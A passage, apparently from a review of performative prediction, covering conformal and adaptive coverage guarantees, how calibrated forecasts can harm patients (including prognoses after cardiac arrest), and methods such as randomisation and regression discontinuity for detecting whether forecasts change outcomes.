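The last term allows for applicants' reactions to the new cut-off, and τ must be at least the rate at which those reactions can raise the expected loss. Suppose the limit is 0.3, τ is 1.4 and the lender wants to raise the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.3. If the new cut-off would give a loss of 0.12 on the current data and the sampling margin is 0.04, the total is 0.12 + 0.04 + 1.4 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.30, so the lender can raise it. The lender stops raising the cut-off when the permitted increase becomes very small.

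With a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, every cut-off in the series keeps the expected loss within the limit, and the final cut-off's expected loss is within a stated distance of that limit. This requires independent data in each round, a loss that changes continuously and never falls as the cut-off rises, and a starting point known to be safe. The weakest assumption is that the lender knows a large enough τ in advance. Li and colleagues suggest relying on knowledge of the field, which may be limited for a rule nobody has tried.

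The experiment used credit records and simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that would get them approved. Each round had 2,000 cases. The limit on the loss was 0.3, and the final loss was supposed to be no more than 0.082 below it. The calculated sensitivity was at most 1.38. With τ at 1 or 2, almost none of the 1,000 runs missed the target range. The failure rate reached the permitted 10% only when τ was between 0.2 and 0.5, so the theoretical requirement was stricter than necessary in this case.

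A second experiment limited the average loss among the worst 10% of cases. Only 6.4% of applicants in these data fell seriously behind, so each round needed 10,000 cases, and the permitted gap below the limit grew to 0.12. If there is too little data for the requested accuracy, the method leaves the lender at the safe starting point.

This method can still work when the sensitivity is above 1, because the lender only has to bound the effect of the next step, without predicting where repeated retraining would end. The lender can also make that step small.

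The bound can be tighter if the organisation knows exactly how its behaviour will change. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that moves from a safe policy to a new one, while the consequences of each action stay the same. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new one will choose it 30% of the time, each recorded case of that action counts three times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The method then limits how far the agent may depart from the safe policy. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer tests on infeasible designs.

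### Coverage averaged over time

An organisation that sees outcomes quickly can correct its prediction sets as it goes, without assuming any bound on people's reactions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) does this by adjusting the error rate that the conformal method aims for. Suppose the target is 10% and the step size is 0.005, the value used in the paper's experiments. The method then lowers the rate it aims for by 0.45 percentage points after each miss, which widens the next set, and raises it by 0.05 points after each success, which narrows the next set.

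If this rate drops below zero, the set includes every possible value, so it cannot miss and the rate rises. If the rate exceeds 100%, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −0.5% and 100.5%. Each miss or success moves it by a fixed amount, so the number of misses never differs from 10% of all rounds by more than 181. The error in long-run coverage is at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000, whatever produces the outcomes.

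Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility. Conformal sets without the adjustment failed to cover the volatility of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year windows.

A long-run coverage guarantee is weak because useless sets can satisfy it. A method that repeatedly publishes nine sets containing every possible value and then one empty set has exactly 90% long-run coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same objection, that correct long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor informative sets.

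Controlling average coverage very tightly can also make individual sets worse. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares online methods with an ideal forecaster whose sets have exactly 90% coverage in every round. Over a million rounds, the ideal forecaster's count of misses varies by chance by about 300 either way. A method that must keep its count within 181 of the target therefore has to widen or narrow some sets to offset this random variation.

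Gui and colleagues proved that this penalty is negligible if the error in the average may shrink as slowly as 1/√T over T rounds, but becomes dominant if the error must shrink faster. When the slower rate is acceptable, an analyst can use ordinary conformal sets and override them only when the average is about to leave its permitted range. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) makes the steps smaller over time, which also lets the sets stabilize but loosens the long-run guarantee.

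### Why the guarantees don't conflict

Perdomo's calibration guarantee and adaptive conformal inference both work for any response, even one with L above 1, where Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that useful coverage is impossible to guarantee. These results are compatible because coverage at the stable point depends on where retraining ends, and neither method requires knowing that. In the impossibility proof, retraining ends at 99.9% for one response and 0.1% for the other. A forecast of 50% is wrong by only 0.1 points under either response, so it is almost perfectly calibrated even if the forecaster doesn't know which one is real. An online method can likewise correct its sets as outcomes arrive.

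A navigation app that publishes thousands of ranges a day and sees the results within hours can rely on the long-run average, though it should also check how wide its ranges are and how well they cover particular roads. A lender that will use one model for years, and learns about defaults only months later, cannot correct its forecasts so quickly. Coverage at the stable point is more useful to the lender, provided it can run the retraining rounds beforehand. Even then, the 90% is an average over all borrowers and may not hold for a particular group. If the trial rounds could do damage, the step-by-step method of Li and colleagues is more suitable because it limits the loss in every round.

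### Coverage and good outcomes

Coverage alone isn't enough to choose an action, particularly when the decision determines the outcome. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) consider a doctor who has a separate prediction set for each treatment. Suppose there are two treatments, and each set has 90% coverage but they miss the true outcome for different patients. If the doctor picks the treatment whose set looks better, and a set looks better whenever it is too optimistic, coverage for the treatments given can drop to 80%. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage of the outcome that follows the chosen action. They also need a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, to rank the treatments.

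Risk control comes closer to limiting harm, but it counts only the loss the user specifies. In the main credit experiment, about 43% of applicants would fall seriously behind on their payments. A risk limit of 0.3 allowed the lender to automatically approve about 69% of the applicants who would fall behind and still count as safe.

The newspaper also cannot use coverage to choose between its stable forecasts of 10% and 90%. Coverage is 90% in both cases, because the set "no run" is correct for 90% of banks after the 10% forecast, and the set "run" is correct for 90% of banks after the 90% forecast.

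## How a calibrated forecast can do harm

Doctors, teachers and lenders often use forecasts to decide whom to help, but a forecast may be unsafe to act on even if it is calibrated. The argument for this claim has three premises.

1. Calibration limits the gap between a forecast and the rate at which the event happens.
2. It puts no limit on the rate itself. A survival forecast of 30% is calibrated if 30% of the patients survive, just as a forecast of 80% is calibrated if 80% do.
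3. A forecast that changes what people do can change the rate.
4. A forecast can therefore lower the survival rate and still match it.

The earlier example of a newspaper that could correctly publish either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run shows only that a calibrated forecast can do harm. Whether a particular forecast does harm depends on how people respond to it and on what would have happened without it. We can't determine this from calibration, which compares forecasts only with what happened when people received them.

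### Two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital treats everyone who has a certain disease. Half of the patients are at low risk, and 80% of them survive. The other half are at high risk, and 50% of them survive. Without treatment, the rates would be 60% and 30%, so treatment adds 20 percentage points in each group. A model fitted to the hospital's records correctly forecasts survival rates of 80% and 50%.

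The treatment is unpleasant, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 60%. Nothing changes for the low-risk group, but the high-risk group loses the treatment and its survival rate falls to 30%.

| Stage | Forecasts | Survival in the two groups | Overall survival | AUC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors use the model | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% | 65% | 0.66 | 0.205 |
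| After they start using it | 80%, 50% | 80%, 30% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.205 |
| After retraining | 80%, 30% | 80%, 30% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.185 |

Ten more of every hundred patients now die. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who die, goes up because the death rates of the two risk groups have moved further apart. The squared error stays the same because the high-risk group's outcomes have become more predictable by exactly as much as the forecast has become less accurate.

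Only a calibration check reveals a problem, since 30% of the patients with a 50% forecast survive. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model correctly forecasts 80% and 30%. Because 30% is still below the cut-off, the high-risk group remains untreated, and the next year's data match the forecast. The extra deaths continue, even though the calibration error is gone and the squared error is lower than at the start.

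*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for patients with severe lung failure. In its hypothetical example, a hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a forecast survival below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant get a forecast of 9%, so the hospital refuses them ECMO and they die. The retrained model then gives such patients a forecast of 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital's data will not show the improvement, because none of these patients receives ECMO.

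Stricter tests of accuracy would not help the high-risk group. The retrained forecasts are right for each group separately, so they are multicalibrated as well as calibrated. They are also performatively stable, and they are performatively optimal because no other pair of forecasts has a lower squared error on the data it would produce. The only calibrated forecast for the high-risk group is 30%. To get these patients treated, a forecaster would have to exaggerate their chance of survival to above 60%, since only 50% of them would survive with treatment.

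The doctors misused the number. The original 50% was the chance of survival with treatment, and they took it as a sign that treatment was not worthwhile. It did not show how many of these patients would survive without treatment. The harm also depends on what else the hospital could have done. If it had only enough treatment for half of its patients, treating the low-risk group would save as many lives as treating the high-risk group.

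### The claim that calibrated models do no harm on average

According to a standard argument, calibration protects patients. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk of some event is above the level at which the benefits of treatment start to outweigh its drawbacks. If the model is calibrated, treatment is justified on average for people with forecasts above that threshold and not for people with forecasts below it. Using the model is then at least as good on average as treating everyone or treating no one.

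*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) accepts this guarantee but shows that it can hide harm to subgroups. Its example uses a 50% threshold and a population of 50 men and 50 women.

| Forecast | Men | Their true risk | Women | Their true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% |
| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

Both forecasts are calibrated for men and women combined. But the model leads doctors to treat 10 men whose risk is too low to justify treatment and to leave untreated 10 women whose risk is high enough. Both groups would be better off if doctors treated all of the women and none of the men.

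Multicalibration with a test for each sex would reveal this fault. The hospital's high-risk patients have a different problem, because their forecast is correct for their group. The guarantee fails for them because the 60% cut-off does not mark the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. Treatment is worthwhile for everyone in the example when measured by survival.

### When better ranking means harm

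The radiotherapy model in the first section did more damage than this, because using it took the treatment away from the patients who benefited most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used that example to introduce the general question of when a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. They call a model harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one.

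The analysis assumes that there are two groups of patients and that the mix of patients doesn't change. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now treats only the group with the higher forecast, so treatment changes for just one group. If the AUC rises, that group's outcomes have moved away from the other group's, and knowing the old policy is enough to tell whether they have improved or worsened.

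| Event forecast | Old policy | What changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Treat everyone | Patients with low forecasts lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | Treat no one | Patients with high forecasts gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Treat everyone | Patients with low forecasts lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Treat no one | Patients with high forecasts gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |

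The two-group hospital belongs in the top row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC cannot fall if treatment improves survival in both groups and doctors give it to the patients with the better forecasts. So if a hospital stops giving a generally effective drug to its sickest patients, its model will rank patients at least as well as before, whether it ranked them well or badly on the old data.

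They also ran simulations with a range of treatment effects, including treatments that help one group and hurt the other, where the proof doesn't apply. Harmful models appeared even when the treatment effects weren't extreme, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The table can be used to work out whether a model did harm after it was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend it for approving new models and prefer randomised trials for that purpose. The table also assumes a simple treatment history. If doctors had already treated some patients in each group before the model was introduced, both groups' outcomes could change at once, and the AUC alone would not show who had gained or lost.

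### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also considered a model that is calibrated on a hospital's old data and that the hospital then uses to decide whom to treat. They proved that if the model is still calibrated afterwards, then for each group, either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment doesn't affect the group's survival rate. This is because the forecast equalled the group's survival rate before deployment and still equals it afterwards, so the rate can't have changed. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

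The theorem implies that a model fitted to old data should lose its calibration if using it improves anyone's care. Hospitals usually hope instead that a model will stay calibrated after they start using it.

The scope of this result depends on several assumptions. One is that the forecast equals each group's own survival rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues state this explicitly in the 2023 preprint of their paper, where they assume a model that perfectly fits the historical data. Calibration is enough to ensure this when there are only two groups, because a model that leads doctors to treat the groups differently must give them different forecasts, but it is not enough when there are more. Suppose a 50% forecast covers two groups of equal size, and half of each group survives with treatment. Without treatment, 30% of one group and 70% of the other survive. If the hospital stops treating both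 groups, the forecast remains calibrated, although every patient's chance of survival has changed by 20 percentage points.

The theorem also compares only two periods. In the two-group hospital, the retrained model is calibrated on data from the original model's first year and remains calibrated in the second. Deploying the retrained model changed nothing because the high-risk patients had already lost their treatment. An auditor who looked only at these two years would miss the extra deaths, because they began when the hospital adopted the original model.

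The cut-off matters less, because the same conclusion holds without one. If doctors treat a larger or smaller share of a group for any reason, the change in the survival rate equals the change in that share times the effect of treatment, provided that the patients who gain or lose treatment are typical of the group. A more practical worry is that other things change at the same time. If better nursing adds 20 points to survival in the high-risk group just as the hospital stops treating that group, the 50% forecast will still look right.

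The theorem doesn't apply to forecasts that take their own influence into account. On the main road from earlier sections, the chance of a jam is 80% if the app publishes no forecast and 50% if it publishes a forecast of 50%. That forecast would fail a calibration check on data from before the app existed, but it passes on data collected after it is published, and publishing it prevents many jams.

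### When good care makes a model look wrong

A model can fail a calibration check because it helps people prevent the outcomes it forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that forecasts whether a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. When the forecast is high, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and many of the patients never develop the problem. The model then appears to overestimate the risk, especially when the treatment works well, so clinicians may stop trusting it.

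The same thing could have happened in the two-group hospital. If the doctors had responded to the 50% forecast by giving high-risk patients extra care on top of the usual treatment, and 70% of them had survived, the forecast would have been wrong by 20 points, just as it was when they withheld treatment. But the AUC would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.57. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would therefore favor withholding treatment, even though that policy killed patients and the extra care would have saved them.

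Survival is lower than forecast under one policy and higher under the other, so the direction of the calibration error distinguishes the two policies here. This works only because the forecast was exactly right beforehand and nothing else changed. Retraining removes the error under both policies, so it can no longer distinguish them.

Retraining can also undo the benefit. Suppose the doctors give extra care only to patients with a forecast of 60% or less. Once the retrained model gives the high-risk group a forecast of 70%, these patients no longer qualify, and their survival rate drops back to 50%. The next retraining lowers their forecast to 50%, so they get extra care again. This response has no fixed point, so survival keeps alternating between 70% and 50%. When the doctors withheld treatment from the same patients, one round of retraining made the harm permanent.

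### Why nobody notices

People seldom investigate a prediction that came true. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) argue that this makes self-fulfilling predictions worse than other predictions that influence events, apart from any harm they may do. They count a prediction as self-fulfilling if someone found it credible enough to act on and it came true because of that action. Their definition includes predictions that would have come true anyway, which the definition in the first section leaves out.

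Suppose doctors at the two-group hospital read a low forecast as a prediction that the patient will die. Of every 100 high-risk patients who go without treatment, 70 die. If the treatment never kills anyone, 50 of the 70 would have died even with it, and the other 20 die because they didn't get it. King and Mertens call the prediction "operative" for the 50 and "transformative" for the 20. The hospital's records don't distinguish the 50 from the 20, so none of the 70 deaths is good evidence about the prediction.

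Their main example concerns police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted areas, where the additional officers record more crime, so the forecasts seem to work. A second captain uses the forecasts only to share difficult patrols more fairly, without changing how many officers go to each area. After a month she sees that recorded crime was no higher in the predicted areas than elsewhere and starts looking for a fault. A third captain sends officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. Little crime is recorded there, so she also finds out that something is wrong. The first captain, whose forecasts were self-fulfilling, has no reason to check them and will probably trust them more next month.

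The forecasts in this example changed how many crimes the police recorded, possibly without changing how many were committed. Similarly, a teacher who expects a student to succeed may mark the student's essays more generously.

King and Mertens trace most such cases to what they call a process mistake, which is treating something as independent of one's actions when it isn't. The mistake is easy to make when different people produce and use the predictions. An analyst can say she only made a forecast, and a manager can say he only planned for the outcome she forecast. Neither intended the outcome, so it is hard to ask either to justify it. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, likewise argue that predictions that influence events create new responsibilities for developers, regulators and the organisations that use them. They think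 algorithmic fairness researchers have paid too little attention to this, compared with bias and discrimination.

The claim that self-fulfilling predictions produce no error signal needs to be applied carefully when the predictions are probabilities. The hospital's original 50% forecast was self-defeating in the first section's terms, and it did produce an error signal, because survival fell to 30%. The retrained 30% forecast is self-fulfilling, since 50% of these patients would survive if doctors ignored the model and treated everyone. The hospital missed its one chance to notice the harm when it treated the original forecast's error as a reason to retrain.

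### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors face this problem with patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. They test reflexes and brain activity to forecast whether a patient will recover. If the patient seems unlikely to recover, doctors and families often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that almost all deaths from brain injury in one group of patients followed withdrawal of care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was unclear.

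Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that when a patient dies after treatment is withdrawn, the forecast looks correct whether or not the patient could have recovered. When a forecast is too optimistic, treatment continues and everyone sees the error. Doctors therefore keep encountering patients for whom they were too hopeful, often in distressing circumstances, but never those for whom they were too pessimistic. Mertens and colleagues worry that this pushes doctors towards ever more pessimistic forecasts.

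Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many of the patients who died might have recovered. They studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre, of whom 1,431 died with an uncertain prognosis. Most of these deaths followed withdrawal of life support. The rest followed organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and decisions to limit treatment may have contributed to them. Small groups of experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

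| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of patients | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The often quoted figure of 64% thus depends on a very low threshold and on the most optimistic expert in each group. But the experts may have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistaken prognoses. Elmer and colleagues could not check the estimates for these patients. They could only mix in 30 cases of patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and every estimate for these was above 25%.

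Patients whose treatment continued provide more direct evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days. It excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support within the first four weeks. After a year, 33 patients had a good outcome, but none of the 16 with at least two unfavourable test results in the first 14 days did. Studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal is rare or was not practised, also found no false alarms when two tests agreed.

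Single tests in the first week were less reliable. Missing reflexes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome for 5 of the 29 tested patients who later recovered, and a severely abnormal recording of brain activity did so for 2 of 19.

Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment, which suggests that most of the withdrawals did not prevent a recovery. But the study was small. If 5% of patients who recover had two unfavourable results, a sample with 33 recoveries would still include no such patient nearly one time in five. The doctors also knew the test results, which may have affected later care.

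These findings are less reassuring given how early treatment is often withdrawn. Forecasts were very reliable after two weeks of repeated testing, but in the cohort that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter came within 37 hours. Most pessimistic forecasts are probably right, but the early ones are based on weaker evidence, and no one can tell from a hospital's own death records which of them were wrong.

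Hidden errors can also pass from old tests to new ones. Researchers judge a new test by patients' outcomes, which the old tests influenced. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which checks whether the brain responds to electrical stimulation of a nerve. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a false positive, a new test that makes the same mistake is counted as correct. Withholding the new test's results from the treating doctors prevents them from acting on those results, but in one review only 9 of 73 studies reported doing this.

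Models trained on such records have the same problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that a model which counts every death after withdrawal as a poor outcome mostly learns when doctors used to stop treatment. They compared models on patients whose outcomes were known and on patients whose outcomes were uncertain because of withdrawal or another terminal event. Models with a similar AUC on the known cases could give quite different forecasts for the uncertain ones, which are the patients for whom doctors most need a forecast. When they trained their own model to agree more closely with expert estimates for the uncertain cases, it generally became less accurate on the known ones.

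*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would stop a model from learning from its own effects, but it would not necessarily help patients. In the two-group hospital, the forecast for the high-risk group would stay at 50% instead of dropping to 30%. Since 50% is also below the cut-off, these patients would still go without treatment.

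### Welcome self-fulfilling forecasts

Making a forecast come true is sometimes right, because a patient's survival alone is too narrow a measure of harm. Continuing treatment just to find out whether a poor prognosis was correct could leave a patient in a state they would never have accepted. Mertens and colleagues argue that good care can therefore require doctors to act on the prognosis, even though they then can't find out whether it was correct. King and Mertens add that nobody in such a case is necessarily making a process mistake, since the doctors and the family all know that the prognosis will lead to the patient's death.

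Other self-fulfilling forecasts produce results that almost everyone would welcome. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than those of the other pupils. The baseless forecast seems to have helped some children, though later reviewers cautioned against overstating the size of such effects.

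Perdomo regards this kind of influence as the purpose of much social prediction, since people forecast poverty to reduce it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for models that both predict outcomes accurately and steer them in socially desirable directions. It acknowledges that someone then has to decide which directions are desirable.

King and Mertens would reply that a good result doesn't remove the hidden error. Teachers who saw the chosen pupils improve would have good reason to trust a worthless test, and might then trust it when it labelled a child as slow. This is a fair objection to the experiment's method, which depended on misleading the teachers.

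They go further and argue that a fully informed group cannot deliberately bring about a self-fulfilling prediction, because the "prediction" would then just be a plan. This claim seems too strong for public forecasts. Depositors may fully understand that a forecast of a 10% chance of a bank run keeps the chance low by reassuring everyone else. They still have good reason to leave their money in the bank, and the forecast is still correct.

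Whether a self-fulfilling forecast is good or bad also depends on the practice it replaced. Suppose a second hospital has the same two groups of patients but used to treat nobody, and 60% of the low-risk group and 30% of the high-risk group survived. It adopts a model that forecasts these survival rates and starts treating patients whose forecast is above 50%. Survival in the low-risk group rises to 80%, and the retrained model forecasts 80% for that group and 30% for the high-risk group.

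The second hospital's data are now identical to the first's, with the same forecasts, the same survival rates and an AUC of 0.75. Both models are perfectly calibrated. But the first hospital's model lowered overall survival from 65% to 55%, while the second's raised it from 45% to 55%.

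## How to tell whether a forecast changed its outcome

Only their earlier survival rates distinguished the two hospitals in the last example. An organisation may have no earlier rates to compare, and may not know whether its forecasts affect outcomes. Its own records usually can't show whether they do, because a forecaster who changes outcomes can leave the same records as one who only predicts them.

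### Two schools with the same records

Suppose two schools use the same model, which predicts a 60% chance of graduating for students with poor attendance and a 90% chance for everyone else.

| School | Response | Graduation after a 60% forecast | Graduation after a 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | g(x, p) is 60% for poor attenders and 90% for others, whatever the forecast | 60% | 90% |
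| Second | g(x, p) = p for everyone | 60% | 90% |

In the first school, the forecasts have no effect. In the second, teachers adjust their efforts so closely to the forecasts that students graduate at whatever rate is published. Both schools have the same calibration, AUC and squared error, even after a million students. Their results would differ only if a student with poor attendance received a 90% forecast. That student's chance of graduating would be 60% in the first school and 90% in the second, but the model never gives such a student a 90% forecast.

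*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, data cannot separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the features whenever the forecast is a fixed function of those features. People with the same features all receive the same forecast, so there is no one to compare them with who has the same features but received a different one. A regression has the same difficulty separating the effects of two perfectly correlated variables.

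Whether a forecast changed its outcome matters once someone replaces the model. In the simplest example, a forecast p adds αp to the outcome. An analyst who ignores this effect can still predict well while the old model is in use. Under a new model, the analyst's squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the new and old forecasts.

Comparing a forecast with what happened also doesn't show whether the forecast changed the outcome. In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed projection put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The real number was far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes an account that credits the projection with triggering the international response. That may be right, but cases would also have fallen far short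 of the projection if it had been too high from the start, or if governments had already been planning the response.

### Assigning forecasts at random

The most direct way to tell whether a forecast changed its outcome is to break the link between the features and the forecast. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) presents a test that does this for yes-or-no forecasts.

1. For each case, toss a coin to decide whether to forecast "yes" or "no".
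2. Wait for the outcomes, and count how often the event happened in each group.
3. Use a standard test, such as the chi-squared test, to check whether the two rates differ by more than chance would explain.

The coin toss is essential because an ordinary model mostly predicts "yes" when the event is likely anyway. Without the coin toss, the event would occur at different rates in the two groups even if the forecasts had no effect.

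Let g(0) and g(1) be the average probabilities of the event after "no" and "yes". With the usual 5% significance level, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²), where s = g(0) + g(1) and d = g(1) − g(0).

This estimate is optimistic. It puts the expected test result at the threshold for significance, so the actual result will fall below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about twice as many cases.

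| g(0) | g(1) | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 46 | 94 |
| 50% | 60% | 190 | 390 |
| 50% | 55% | 770 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 51% | 19,000 | 39,000 |

For any given number of cases, some effects are too small to detect reliably. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the range of these effects the region of indistinguishability. On a square with g(0) along the bottom and g(1) up the side, the region is a band around the diagonal, where the two are equal. By their formula, the band near the centre of the square includes effects of up to about 14 percentage points with 100 cases per group, 4.4 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 10,000. Effects inside the band can still be important. If a lender's forecasts raise the default rate by one percentage point, there will be 10,000 extra defaults among a million borrowers.

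Another trial of the test used records from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. It treated position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but the effect was tiny. The test detected it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and about 52% of samples of 100,000. This is a useful check on how much data the method needs, but it provides no evidence that forecasts change outcomes, because a position on a page isn't a forecast.

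A negative result is also hard to interpret because the test compares averages. Suppose a "will drop out" forecast brings half the students extra help, raising their chance of graduating by 10 percentage points, but discourages the other half, lowering theirs by 10 points. The average doesn't change, so the test detects no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that in such cases their test can detect an effect but cannot rule one out. Effects can't cancel out this way if forecasts can only make the outcomes they predict more likely. This is true in one model they study, where a forecast that would have been wrong sometimes makes itself come true, and one that would have been right changes nothing.

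### Randomising who sees the forecast

An organisation can measure the effect of disclosing forecasts without issuing false ones. It calculates a genuine forecast for everyone and randomly chooses whose forecasts to disclose. The effect of disclosure is then the difference in outcomes between people who were told their forecast and people who were not. This comparison does not show what would have happened if people had been given a different forecast.

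Researchers have run trials of this kind on early-warning systems, which schools use to identify students likely to drop out. They randomised whole schools rather than individual students. When counsellors have limited time, showing them one student's forecast may draw their attention away from a classmate whose forecast is hidden, so comparing the two would overstate the benefit. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out more generally that changing one person's forecast can have a different effect from changing the model for everybody.

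The largest trial, in 2014, covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that chronic absence fell slightly after a year in schools that adopted a system, but suspensions and low grade averages did not change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also found a reduction in course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to show whether more students graduated.

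### Students on either side of a cut-off

Wisconsin's education department ran an early-warning system from 2012 to 2023. Every year it estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, hoping that the high-risk label would be self-defeating.

In Perdomo and colleagues' records of about 215,000 students, the risk labels ranked students well: nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But the forecast chances of graduating were far too low. Among white students with a forecast of around 35%, about 80% graduated. This gap could mean that the warnings worked or that the model had been wrong all along, and the records fit both explanations.

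Perdomo and colleagues separated these explanations with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Students received the high-risk label if their forecast was below roughly 75.5%. Students at 75.4% and 75.6% are almost the same, but only the student at 75.4% gets priority. If the label affects graduation, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off. The researchers fitted a straight line to the outcomes on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They also checked that forecasts did not bunch on one side and that students on both sides had similar backgrounds.

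| Change of label | Distance from cut-off | Students | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | Within 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 points | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high risk | Within 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | Within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate risk | Within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

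The main estimate is the gain of 4.8 points, which would be a large benefit if real, but all the intervals include zero. Even if the true effect were 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The study estimated a jump in graduation at the cut-off but could not rule out that there was none, and the version published in 2025 keeps that caveat. Later work has sometimes described this result too confidently. For example, Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing a jump.

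The design also compares only a high-risk label with a moderate-risk one, for students near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about students with much lower forecasts or about having no system. If counsellors took time from moderate-risk students to help high-risk ones, part of the gap between the groups would come from moderate-risk students doing worse. Still, the labels seem unlikely to account for most of the pessimism in the forecasts. They would have had to raise some students' graduation rates by about 45 points, and the highest value in the main interval is 11.6.

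Schools may have done little with the labels. About a third of districts did not log in regularly, although the cut-off analysis left out districts that had not logged in every year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that schools had no set rules for acting on the forecasts and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Without that record, researchers cannot tell whether schools ignored the warnings or acted on them without effect.

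### Learning from a model already in use

Sometimes an analyst can estimate how an outcome responds to a forecast without running an experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues looked for features of ordinary prediction systems that make this possible. All of their methods require the organisation to have kept a record of its forecasts, which many data sets lack.

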